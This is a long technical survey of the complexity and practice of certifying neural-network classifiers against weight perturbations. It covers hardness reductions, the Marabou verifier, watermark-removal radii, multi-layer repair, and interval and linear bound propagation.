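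Some verification software translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is in NP, so unless NP and ∃ℝ are equal, no polynomial-size translation can capture every network in which weights vary together.

### A single radius for all weights

Wurm's construction depends on two features that many networks lack. First, the weight q serves two connections. Convolutional layers reuse weights like this, but in a fully connected network each weight serves one connection, and a box cannot force two weights to be equal. Second, the construction holds many weights at exactly 1, so the theorem does not cover the usual weight ball, in which one radius applies to every weight.

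Wurm leaves the unshared case open. He also leaves open the case of faults in a single weight, which he expects to be NP-hard but not ∃ℝ-hard. His paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026, and nobody else seems to have confirmed or extended the theorem yet. He says that he used a language model to draft arguments and that he checked every proof himself. The reduction is short enough to check by hand.

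No published result appears to settle the complexity of exact verification when the allowed perturbations form a ball with a single radius and the network has no shared weights. But older work on interval matrices, whose entries each vary within an interval, answers much of the question. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and colleagues prove in *Computing the Cube of an Interval Matrix Is NP-Hard* that finding the exact range of a product of three interval matrices is NP-hard. For two matrices it is easy, because each uncertain entry appears only once in the formula for an entry of the product.

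Their proof translates into a network with two hidden layers of n identity units and a fixed input of 1. Let the nominal weights into the first hidden layer be zero, let an n × n matrix B of whole numbers connect the hidden layers, and let the nominal weights to both classes be zero. The correct class has a bias c, which is the nominal margin. Every weight may move by up to e, and the biases stay fixed. The smallest margin is then

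c − 2e²·M(B) − 2e³n²

where M(B) is the largest value of Σ sᵢ·Bᵢⱼ·tⱼ when every sᵢ and tⱼ is either +1 or −1.

Let hⱼ be the weight into unit j of the first hidden layer, and let uᵢ be the difference between the two output weights of unit i in the second. The margin is c minus the sum of uᵢ(Bᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ)hⱼ over all pairs, where dᵢⱼ is the change to a middle weight. The sum is linear in each variable separately, so it reaches its maximum when each is at an end of its interval, with uᵢ = ±2e and hⱼ = ±e. The best choice of dᵢⱼ then adds 2e³ for every pair, whatever the signs of uᵢ and hⱼ, so letting the middle weights vary adds only a constant to the maximum.

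Rohn (1996), in *Checking Properties of Interval Matrices*, proves that M(B) is NP-hard to compute. He starts from the maximum-cut problem, in which the task is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Put n on the diagonal of B, −1 wherever an edge joins two points, and 0 elsewhere. Then

M(B) = n² − 2 × (number of edges) + 4 × (largest cut)

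In a triangle the largest cut has 2 edges, so M(B) = 9 − 6 + 8 = 11. To test whether M(B) is at least some whole number L, choose c = 2e²L + 2e³n². The smallest margin is then 2e²(L − M(B)), which is positive exactly when M(B) is less than L. The certificate question is therefore co-NP-hard when all weights have the same radius and none are shared, whatever that radius is. One could object that a network with zeros in its outer layers is an unusual classifier, and perturbing those zero weights does change them by an infinite percentage.

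The construction also works for ReLU networks if the radius is less than 1/(8n²). Fixed biases of e keep the first hidden layer from going negative. Each unit in the second hidden layer is paired with another that has the opposite weights, and the biases of both cancel the shift from the first layer. At the nominal middle weights, the two ReLUs in a pair then add up to an absolute value. Perturbing the middle weights now changes the result slightly, but by less than half the effect of changing M(B) by 1, so the margin still shows whether M(B) reaches L.

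For networks with identity activations and no shared weights, the certification problem is in co-NP. If all weights but one are fixed, the margin is a linear function of the remaining weight, so that weight can be moved to one end of its interval without increasing the margin. Doing this for each weight in turn leads to a corner of the box. So if any weights in the box cause an error, some corner does too, and that corner is a short proof of the error because specifying it takes only one of two values for each weight.

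In ReLU networks, the worst-case weights may lie in the interior of the box of allowed weights. For example, a few units can compute |w| from a weight w used in only one connection, and |w| is smallest at w = 0, which can be inside the box. It is therefore still open whether verification is ∀ℝ-hard for ReLU networks without shared weights.

| What varies (fixed input, box) | Network | Certificate question |
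|---|---|---|
| Final layer | ReLU | polynomial time |
| All weights, one hidden layer, no sharing | ReLU | polynomial time |
| First-layer biases, any depth | ReLU | co-NP-complete |
| All weights with one radius, any depth, no sharing | identity | co-NP-complete |
| All weights with one radius, any depth, no sharing | ReLU | co-NP-hard, in ∀ℝ |
| Some weights, including shared ones | ReLU | ∀ℝ-complete |

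### Random noise does not remove the hardness

All these networks have carefully chosen weights, but adding a little random noise to the weights is not guaranteed to make verification easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that under a standard assumption, such noise does not guarantee polynomial expected time for input verification. The simplex method for linear programming does have this guarantee. It can take exponential time on specially designed inputs, but its expected time is polynomial after small random changes to the numbers.

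In one model, an adversary chooses the network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise. The noisy values are then clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a fine grid. A verifier sees the noisy network and must decide exactly whether its output stays below a threshold for all inputs in a box.

Soltanalian also encodes a 3-SAT formula, this time with four ReLU units per clause. For each literal with value ℓ, one unit computes ReLU(ℓ − ½) and enters the output with weight 2/3. A fourth unit computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and enters with weight −1. Suppose that k of the three literals are true and the rest false. If k is at least 1, the clause contributes

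(2/3)(k/2) − (k/3 − 1/3) = 1/3

and if k is 0 it contributes nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The largest output over the box is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

Noise on thousands of coefficients could easily exceed the change in output from one clause. The proof therefore uses a stronger hardness theorem by Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at most 90% can be. With m clauses, the largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.9m/3 in the second. A threshold of 19m/60 is halfway between them, m/60 from each.

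The standard deviation of the noise is 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian bounds how much each coefficient can move the output and adds up the effects. His bound on the total shift averages about 0.009m, roughly half the available m/60. Both grow in proportion to m, so the same noise level works for formulas of every size. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the formulas in the proof, which have m ≥ 64 clauses.

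Suppose an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over the noise, whatever network the adversary chose. One could then translate a formula into a network, add noise, run the verifier and read off the answer. This would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, with a small probability of error, for every problem in NP. Problems with such algorithms form the class BPP, which most researchers believe does not contain NP.

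A simulation illustrates why the gap has to grow with the network. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small network and recorded the noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the right answer half the time. That level stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the gap, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one copy did.

In his theorem, random noise is added to the weights once, the verifier knows the resulting weights, and only the inputs are uncertain. A certificate for a weight ball must instead cover every weight vector in the ball. The identity layer from the bias reduction connects the two problems. If that layer stays free of noise, verifying the noisy network over a box of inputs is the same as verifying it for one input over a box of first-layer biases. Random noise in the other weights therefore does not make certification over those biases easy either.

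### Trained networks and approximate answers

The hard networks in these proofs encode formulas, graphs and equations, and training on images is very unlikely to produce them. Soltanalian states that his theorem does not predict running times on trained networks. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that no fast method can verify every network exactly, but it does not establish how many of the networks in use are hard to verify.

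When only one layer varies, the difficulty of exact verification depends largely on how many ReLU units can switch between on and off within the ball. If k units can switch, verification requires solving at most 2^k linear programs, which is about a million for k = 20 and about 10¹⁸ for k = 60. A smaller radius usually leaves fewer units that can switch, so the same network may be easy to verify at one radius and infeasible to verify at a larger one. When several layers vary, the problem can be hard even if no units can switch. For example, certification is already co-NP-complete for identity networks, which have no such units.

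A sound method needs only a positive lower bound on the smallest margin, not its exact value, and some lower bounds can be computed quickly for every network. But unless P = NP, no fast method can give a bound that is always close to the exact value. The network of Sälzer and Lange shows this if each clause contains three different variables. When the formula has a satisfying assignment, the smallest margin is 0. Otherwise it is at least 1, because changing the input to bring a false clause closer to being satisfied loses at least as much in the first sum as it gains. Estimating the smallest margin with an error below ½ would therefore solve 3-SAT.

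Allowing a proportional error does not help in general. *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, by Kreinovich and Kosheleva, shows that when a polynomial's variables lie in intervals, even finding an interval that encloses its range and is at most twice as wide is NP-hard. These results allow a method to give tight bounds on most trained networks, but its bounds must be loose on some.

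Tolerance removes the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ. Suppose a verifier must distinguish networks in which some weight vector in the ball brings the margin to zero or below from networks in which the margin is at least δ throughout the ball, and may give either answer for networks in between. A fault then always has a short proof, because the bad weights can be rounded to finitely many digits while keeping the margin below δ, and the number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the number of digits in δ. This puts the fault question back in NP. It remains NP-hard because the margins of 0 and at least 1 in the 3-SAT network are far enough apart. Bournez and colleagues use a similar tolerance for input verification with smooth activation functions and find that this problem is also NP-complete. Storing weights with finitely many digits has the same effect on the fault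 question as tolerance, because every fault then has a finite description.

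## Exact search with Marabou and where it stops

Hardness results concern the worst networks, so a complete verifier may still settle the question for a particular network within minutes. Marabou is an open-source complete verifier, normally used to analyse networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. With a different encoding, it can also handle uncertain weights exactly, provided they all belong to one layer.

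### How Marabou decides a question about a fixed network

Marabou takes a description of a fault and looks for values that satisfy it. For a classifier, the description contains the allowed range of each input, a linear equation for each weighted sum, a ReLU constraint for each hidden unit, and the condition that the margin is zero or less. Values that satisfy all of these are a counterexample. If Marabou proves that none exist, the margin is positive for every allowed input.

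Without the ReLU constraints, the simplex method could solve the problem. It moves between corners of the region that the linear constraints allow until it finds a solution or shows that the region is empty. A ReLU is piecewise linear, with two pieces. Marabou begins with a linear relaxation of the ReLUs and restricts a unit to one of its pieces only when the relaxation is not enough to solve the problem, rather than trying all 2^k combinations of pieces for k units.

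Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, hidden units a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and margin 0.6 − a + 2b. The relaxation replaces a = ReLU(x) with three inequalities, a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a ≤ (x + 1)/2, and treats b similarly. A linear program then finds an apparent fault at x = 0.5, a = 0.75 and b = 0, where the margin is −0.15. But ReLU(0.5) is 0.5, so the real network never produces these values. The search now splits on a:

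- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0. Since b is never negative, the margin is at least 0.6.
- If x ≥ 0, then a = x. Adding b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2b ≥ x − 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 − x + x − 0.5 = 0.1.

Neither case contains a fault, so the margin is positive for every allowed x, and the search never had to split on b.

Marabou also tightens bounds between splits. Restricting one unit narrows the ranges of others, and a unit whose weighted sum can no longer change sign becomes linear. For example, in the case x ≤ 0, x − 0.5 is always negative, so b must be zero. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) lists seven methods for computing such bounds. The default method carries linear upper and lower bounds from layer to layer and runs each time the search reaches a new case. Within each case, Marabou measures how far its current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total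 violation to zero. If it has to split again, it chooses the unit that most affects that total.

These changes made the tool much faster. Wu and colleagues compared it with an early version on 745 problems, allowing one processor core and one hour for each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

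Mixed-integer programming expresses the choice between the two pieces of a ReLU with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If the weighted sum z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, four inequalities describe a = ReLU(z) exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces a to equal z, and setting d = 0 forces a to be zero. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then branches on d. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities reduce to the same kind of relaxation as in the example above, so tight bounds l and u help here too. In an optional mode, Marabou computes the bounds itself and passes the program to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues included this mode because each approach can do well on problems where the other is slow.

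### Turning weights into inputs

The same software can answer questions about weights, as Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*. They fix the input and let the weights of one layer vary. The layers before it are unaffected, so every activation v_k that enters the perturbed layer is a known number. The weighted sum of unit j in that layer is

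Σ (W_jk + d_jk) v_k, summed over k

where the W_jk are the nominal weights and the d_jk are the unknown changes. The sum is linear in the unknowns. Goldberger and colleagues therefore build a second network that takes the changes d_jk as its inputs and uses the known activations v_k as its first-layer weights. Its remaining layers are copies of the original ones. Letting each input of this network range from −e to e describes the weight box, so any complete verifier for input perturbations can decide the certificate question for one layer. A binary search over e then finds the exact radius, up to a small tolerance.

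For a question about a single test example, a verifier can treat a fully connected layer's weighted sums as the unknowns instead of its weights. The layer's units do not share weights, so each sum varies independently, by at most e·Σ|v_k| in either direction. This reduces the number of unknowns from 117,600 to 150 for a layer with 784 inputs and 150 units.

The last layer is easier still because no ReLU follows it. In the three-weight network from the first section, w = 1 gives h = 1, and the certificate question becomes a linear program:

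minimise p − q, subject to 2 − e ≤ p ≤ 2 + e and 1 − e ≤ q ≤ 1 + e

Its solution is 1 − 2e, which reaches zero at e = 0.5. If only w varies, the output weights are known and the margin is ReLU(w), which a verifier can handle with at most one split. If all three weights vary, the margin is (p − q) × ReLU(w). The encoding no longer works because the hidden value is not a known number and so cannot serve as a weight in the second network.

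Certifying each layer separately does not make up for this. Suppose the other class in the three-weight network also has a fixed bias of 0.75. At e = 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.15 if only w varies and 0.05 if only the output weights vary. If all three weights vary, it is 0.72 − 0.75 = −0.03, so the weight box contains an error even though both single-layer certificates are valid.

### How much change removes a watermark

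Goldberger and colleagues used their encoding to test watermarks, which are secret inputs that let an owner recognise a stolen model. They call a set of watermarks δ-resilient if every network within distance δ of the original gives the same answers on all of them. In other words, worst-case accuracy on the set stays at 100%. The smallest weight change that removes one watermark is that example's exact radius.

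The test network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. It has 784 inputs, a single hidden layer of 150 ReLU units and 10 outputs, and its training included 100 watermarks. Only the 1,500 weights of the output layer could change. Removing a single watermark took a change of 0.30 to 0.38 in the largest-entry norm, or about 22 to 36 in the sum norm. Apart from rounding, this proves that no output-layer change smaller than 0.30 in the largest-entry norm can remove any of the 100 watermarks.

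For every watermark, the new label was the class that had originally scored second highest. Goldberger and colleagues report this as an observation, but it follows from the dual-norm test for linear classifiers. A given radius reduces the margin over every other class by the same maximum amount, so the class with the second-highest score is the first that can exceed the original. The test also gives the exact radii without a solver. In Goldberger and colleagues' small example, the hidden activations are 0 and 2 and the margin is 4. Dividing the margin by twice the sum of the activations gives a radius of 1 in the largest-entry norm, which matches the result of their linear program. The solver becomes useful when one change must alter several predictions together.

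| Watermarks removed together | Average change (largest-entry norm) | Range of changes | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.38 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.33 to 1.87 | 59% |
| 25 | 1.86 | 1.45 to 2.09 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 5.1% |

Each of these modified networks also gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Changes of up to 2.18 to the last-layer weights can reduce accuracy on the digits to 5.1% or less, although the search was designed to remove watermarks, not to reduce accuracy. The worst case at that radius must be below 5.1%, because some of the 25-watermark changes were smaller than 2.18 and reduced accuracy to 0.27%.

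The results for sets of watermarks are less certain to be minimal than those for single watermarks. A linear program requires a specified class to overtake the original for each watermark, and with nine options each, five watermarks allow 59,049 combinations. Goldberger and colleagues do not explain how they chose among them. They also sampled the sets, so 0.33 is the smallest change in their sample, and another set of five may need less.

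They stopped at five watermarks in the sum norm because the queries became slow. They attribute the slowness to the norm's absolute values, which they passed to Marabou instead of a linear-program solver. A standard reformulation with one extra variable per weight would have kept the problem linear once the replacement classes were fixed. One change in this norm, computed to remove five watermarks, removed 80 of the 100 with little loss of accuracy, so watermarks may fail together far more often than their number suggests.

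Goldberger and colleagues give no running times for the watermark queries. Their other experiment, on a network from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, ran for several days without finishing. The network violated a safety property, and they tried to repair it by repeatedly finding a counterexample and computing the smallest last-layer change that corrects all the counterexamples found so far. Each of three repairs changed one or two weights by about 0.002 or 0.003. They stopped the program while it was checking the property after the third repair. Verifying the property was the difficult step because it covered a whole range of inputs, while each repair involved only a few fixed ones.

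### Several layers at once

Wurm showed that when weights in several layers vary, products of unknowns can take the problem outside NP unless NP = ∃ℝ. Marabou 2.0 accepts more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, but it is complete only for linear and piecewise-linear ones. Its method for refining other nonlinear functions handles only sigmoid and tanh.

A solver could instead divide each uncertain weight's range into short intervals and bound the products on each piece. With fine enough pieces, this settles any case where the smallest margin is clearly above or below zero. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of weights, and the search may never settle a case where the smallest margin is exactly zero. If each weight can take only finitely many values, as with quantised weights or bit flips, the products can again be encoded exactly.

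*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) avoids the products by cutting the network at an intermediate layer and choosing values for that layer's output. Once those values are fixed, each part of the network is a separate single-layer problem. The first part has to produce the chosen values, and the second has to turn them into the desired prediction. A search then tries other intermediate values and keeps the result with the smallest weight change. It tries only values on a grid, which had a step size of 0.5 in the experiments.

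Their small example shows why it matters to consider changes to several layers at once. One prediction has a gap of 0.1 between its two scores. The smallest single-layer change that flips it has size 2.21 in the sum norm, but a two-layer change of size 2.11 is enough. That change lowers an early weight from 0.01 to 0, which removes most of the activation reaching the output, and raises one output weight from −1 to 1.1. A guarantee for all single-layer changes up to size 2.2 would not cover this smaller two-layer change.

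The experiments used another MNIST classifier, with six hidden layers of 20 units each. The task was to correct one or two wrong predictions, which is mathematically the same as making correct ones wrong. The size of a weight change is measured as the largest absolute change to any single weight.

| Layers free | Predictions to correct | Queries | Average change | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
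| Last only | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0307 | 1,000 s |
| Two | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0305 | 1,000 s |
| Last only | 2 | 2,000 | 0.0464 | 1,000 s |
| Two | 2 | 2,000 | 0.0459 | 1,000 s |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 0.251 | 3,600 s |

The last-layer search usually found an answer within a minute. The two-layer search took longer and reduced the average change by only about 1%. These runs used a greedy search, which moves to the neighbouring grid point that gives the smallest change. In a smaller comparison on 100 single-prediction queries, the greedy search found changes averaging 0.0133, compared with 0.0139 for a tree search and 0.152 for random sampling.

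Every change the method returns corrects the chosen predictions, but most are minimal only in a narrow sense. A last-layer change is the smallest possible for that layer. A two-layer change combines the smallest changes for one choice of cutting point and intermediate values, and another choice might give a smaller change overall. Refaeli and Katz state this limit, but Wu and colleagues later cite the work among methods that find provably minimal changes.

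The three-layer result is probably not minimal. A three-layer repair can leave two of the layers unchanged, so the true three-layer minimum cannot exceed the last-layer minimum for the same input. None of the 2,000 last-layer repairs of a single prediction needed a change above 0.1875, yet the three-layer search returned 0.251.

If a weight change may not be the smallest, its size is only an upper bound on the exact radius, like the result of any other search.

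### Early layers and many examples

A perturbation in the last layer needs no case splits, but one in the first layer can affect every hidden unit. If an image's pixel values add up to 100, a radius of 0.01 lets every first-layer sum move by as much as 1 in either direction. In Refaeli and Katz's network, up to 120 ReLUs could become uncertain, which gives about 10³⁶ combinations of linear pieces. Bound tightening usually removes most of these combinations, but it isn't guaranteed to remove enough.

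Perturbing the weights of a single layer leads to the same kind of problem as perturbing the input, so results for input perturbations give some idea of the difficulty. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network.

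Computing worst-case accuracy requires applying the same weight perturbation to every example in the test set. Goldberger and colleagues handle several examples by copying the network once per example and applying the same weight changes to every copy. The weighted sums can no longer replace the weights as unknowns, because the same changes determine the sums for every example. If the hidden layer of their watermark network varied, 10,000 test images would require 1.5 million ReLU constraints.

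The solver would also have to choose which examples fail, even when only the last layer varies. A straightforward mixed-integer encoding would need a variable for each example and each wrong class, or 90,000 for 10,000 digits. There is no such choice when searching for the smallest change that removes all 100 watermarks, but if removing any 50 is enough, there are about 10²⁹ sets to choose from. Exact search is more realistic for small batches of examples.

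### Numerical errors and proofs

Most solvers calculate with rounded numbers. A rounding error can make a real fault appear impossible, and the solver then issues a false certificate.

Marabou can guard against this by recording a proof of each certificate. The method rests on Farkas' lemma: if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. In the case x ≥ 0 of the earlier example, the relevant constraints are

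−b ≤ 0, x − 0.5 − b ≤ 0, 0.6 − x + 2b ≤ 0

The last one is the condition for a fault. Adding all three gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false, so there is no fault in this case. Marabou stores the multipliers for each case in a tree that follows the splits. A separate checker then walks through the tree and repeats the arithmetic. The checker is easier to trust than the solver because it is a much simpler program.

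Wu and colleagues report proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, with little extra running time. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the more than 1.46 million final cases in these proofs, and a solver that Wu and colleagues trust confirmed the rest. In 2024, proof production worked with only some of Marabou's features, not including parallel solving, and a formally verified checker was still in development.

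Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. A new tool called Agate had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor showing to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts therefore include many failures that are not false proofs.

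The organisers also tightened the rules on rounding that year. Earlier rules let a counterexample miss the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal.

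A user can allow for numerical error by requiring the margin to be at least some small positive number, rather than just above zero. This often reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the three-weight network with only the last layer free, requiring a margin of 0.001 lowers the radius from 0.5 to 0.4995.

### Complete tools in 2026

Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and was the best tool that ran without a graphics processor, but it was not among the 13 tools in 2026. The leading tools now combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with case splitting. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved and no incorrect results. Its two developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so writing the code is probably no longer the main obstacle to building a verifier for uncertain weights.

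Existing tools suffice for a single layer, because Goldberger and colleagues' encoding turns the question into an ordinary input problem. For several layers, the competition provides little evidence about whether they suffice, since every benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe puts the uncertainty in the inputs. Among the 13 tool descriptions, only the one for NNV, from Vanderbilt University, mentions weight perturbations. NNV can compute exact output sets for some input problems, but it is unclear from the description whether it handles weight perturbations exactly.

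These tools can already handle products of unknowns. α,β-CROWN can verify small transformers, whose attention layers multiply uncertain values together, and it can split on general nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs. The competition's new problem format also allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one query. This should make it easier to state a question in which several test examples share one weight perturbation, but it would not reduce the number of cases a solver must search.

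## Interval and linear bounds on the output

When the weights of several layers vary together, most sound methods compute a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of its exact value. If the bound is positive, the test example is certified. The simplest way to compute such a bound is to give every number in the computation a range and carry the ranges forward from the input to the class scores.

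### Carrying ranges through the layers

Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Adding two intervals means adding their lower bounds and their upper bounds. Multiplying an interval by a fixed number scales both bounds, and a negative number also swaps them. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both bounds gives the range of its output. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their bounds.

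For a fixed input x, the weighted sums in the first layer vary independently, each by at most e·Σ|x_k| in either direction, as in the single-layer encoding for Marabou. If the biases vary too, the limit is e(1 + Σ|x_k|), and the ranges are exact in both cases.

In later layers an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain activation. Suppose that the weight is W + d, with |d| at most e, and the activation is m + s, with |s| at most r. Then

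(W + d)(m + s) = Wm + Ws + dm + ds

so the product lies within |W|r + e|m| + er of Wm. Taking the four products of the ends can give a slightly narrower range. That calculation is simpler after a ReLU, as *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes, because the activation is then never negative. The smallest product always uses the lower end of the weight, paired with the smallest activation if that end is positive and the largest if it is negative.

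In the three-weight network from the first section, the hidden value h lies between 1 − e and 1 + e. The correct score ph is at least (2 − e)(1 − e), and the other score qh is at most (1 + e)². Subtracting gives

margin ≥ (2 − e)(1 − e) − (1 + e)² = 1 − 5e

This bound certifies every radius below 0.2, although the exact radius is 0.5. The bound is loose because it uses the smallest value of h in the first score and the largest in the second, and no single weight vector can produce both.

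Subtracting one class's score from the other's before computing the ranges removes the error. The margin is (p − q)h, and p − q can be treated as a single output weight between 1 − 2e and 1 + 2e. The margin is therefore at least (1 − 2e)(1 − e), which is the exact minimum. Verifiers for uncertain inputs also bound score differences, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines interval propagation with these differences as its target.

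Folding the comparison into the last layer affects only that layer. If the scores ph and qh first pass through another layer that copies them with fixed weights of 1, the network still computes the same function and has the same exact radius. But the last layer now subtracts two units with separate ranges, so the bound is again 1 − 5e.

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on the margin as long as each uncertain quantity enters the margin only once. After folding, this is true of every network with one hidden layer, a fixed input and no shared weights. It is also true of a chain of single units of any length. In wider networks with two or more hidden layers, several paths lead from one hidden unit to the margin, and interval arithmetic treats the values along those paths as unrelated.

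Plain intervals remain in use because they require little computation. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from a box containing every weight vector that training could have reached if up to k training examples had been different. It then propagates a fixed test input through the network with these interval weights to bound the loss at every weight vector in the box. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, compute such boxes by tracking the effect of changed training data through each training step. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval propagation to bound accuracy for their certified update regions.

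### Linear bounds on ReLUs and products

Linear bounds keep some of the dependencies between quantities that intervals lose, because they bound a quantity from below and above with linear functions of earlier quantities instead of fixed numbers.

A ReLU needs this treatment only if its weighted sum z can take either sign. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

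for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through zero. For l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). The area between the two lines is 6 for α = 0, 3 for α = 0.75 and 2 for α = 1, while the interval from 0 to 3 corresponds to a rectangle of area 12.

The relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. With α = 1, the lower line falls to −1 at z = −1, although ReLU is never negative. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that α = 0 guarantees a relaxation at least as tight as the interval one. Newer verifiers optimize the slopes by gradient descent. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the resulting bounds are competitive with those of a linear program.

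Products need bounds of their own. If a lies between a₁ and a₂ and b lies between b₁ and b₂, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound on ab that is linear in a and b. The other pairs of ends give the remaining McCormick inequalities:

- ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁
- ab ≥ a₂b + b₂a − a₂b₂
- ab ≤ a₂b + b₁a − a₂b₁
- ab ≤ a₁b + b₂a − a₁b₂

Backward substitution combines these bounds. It starts from the margin and replaces each quantity with a linear function of the quantities before it, until only the weights and a constant remain. To keep the result a lower bound on the margin, it uses the linear lower bound of each quantity with a positive coefficient and the linear upper bound of each quantity with a negative one.

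For the three-weight network at e = 0.1, the first and third inequalities give

ph ≥ 1.9h + 0.9p − 1.71

qh ≤ 1.1h + 0.9q − 0.99

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

margin ≥ 0.8h + 0.9p − 0.9q − 0.72

Since w stays positive, h equals w. The right side is smallest at w = 0.9, p = 1.9 and q = 1.1, where it equals 0.72, the exact smallest margin. Plain intervals give 0.5. This calculation gives a tighter bound because it collects the two terms in h before choosing a value for h, so both scores use the same value. It still works with the extra copying layer, since both scores are positive and their ReLUs are exactly linear.

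The choice of inequality for qh affects how large a radius can be certified. Using the fourth inequality gives a bound of 1 − 3e − 2e² at radius e, which is 0.68 at e = 0.1. This bound certifies radii only up to about 0.28, whereas the third inequality certifies radii up to 0.5.

The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers applies to any linear function of the weights, so it gives the minimum over other weight balls too. The function above equals 0.98 at the nominal weights, and its coefficients 0.8, 0.9 and −0.9 form a vector of Euclidean length about 1.50. Its minimum over the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 is therefore about 0.98 − 0.1 × 1.50 = 0.83. Interval propagation must first enclose the ball in a box, so it cannot certify a lower bound above 0.72.

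### The first certificate for weight changes

Weng and colleagues published the first certificate of this kind in 2020, adapting linear bounds developed for uncertain inputs. Their main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks in which the weights of one layer vary. As in the encoding for Marabou, the activations v_k that enter this layer are known, so its products of weights and activations need no McCormick inequalities, and only the ReLUs after that layer introduce error.

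Backward substitution gives each unit s of the perturbed layer a coefficient c_s. In the box, the lower bound on a class score is then

(linear bound at the nominal weights) − e × Σ|c_s| × Σ|v_k|

The upper bound has the same form with a plus sign and its own coefficients. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the example is certified. The coefficients depend on e, because a larger radius widens the ranges that determine the ReLU lines. Weng and colleagues therefore find the certified radius by binary search.

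Bounding the class scores separately can certify a much smaller radius than the exact one. If only w varies in the three-weight network, the correct score is at least 2(1 − e) and the other is at most 1 + e, so the test passes for e below 1/3, while the exact radius is 1. If only the last layer varies, the separate bounds give the exact radius, because the two scores then use different weights.

For several perturbed layers, Weng and colleagues combine their linear bounds with intervals. The linear bounds give the range of each activation up to the second perturbed layer. From there on, they use the range derived above for a product, which extends |W|r + e|m| + er on either side of Wm. In the three-weight network, this certifies perturbations up to about 0.19, slightly less than plain intervals, because the four products of the endpoints would give a narrower range. The published formula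 for the lower end mistakenly adds the term e·Σ|m| instead of subtracting it, so a program that followed it could issue false certificates.

The quantisation experiment uses the certified radii to limit how far rounding can move the weights. Each layer's limit is a percentile, usually the median, of the radii computed on 100 training images. An optimiser then looks for rounded weights that keep the training loss low and stay within that distance of the nominal weights. The experiment covered networks of 2 to 10 layers with 4, 6 and 8 bits per weight. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the limit raised the test accuracy of a quantised eight-layer network by around 10%.

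The choice of percentile had little effect on accuracy, but much larger limits reduced it. In a six-layer network with 6-bit weights, accuracy was 83.4% with the smallest certified radius as the limit and 83% with the largest. It fell to 76.1% when the limit was ten times the largest radius.

The experiment supports using the limit in training, but the rounded networks have no guarantee. A limit set at the median certified radius exceeds the radius of about half the images, and each radius covers changes to only one layer, while quantisation changes them all. Weng and colleagues also report certified radii as small as 0.000002 for layers before the last. Their 8-bit scheme allows at most 129 values, too few to keep the rounding error of every weight that small. In such layers the limit probably only pulls the rounded weights towards the nominal ones.

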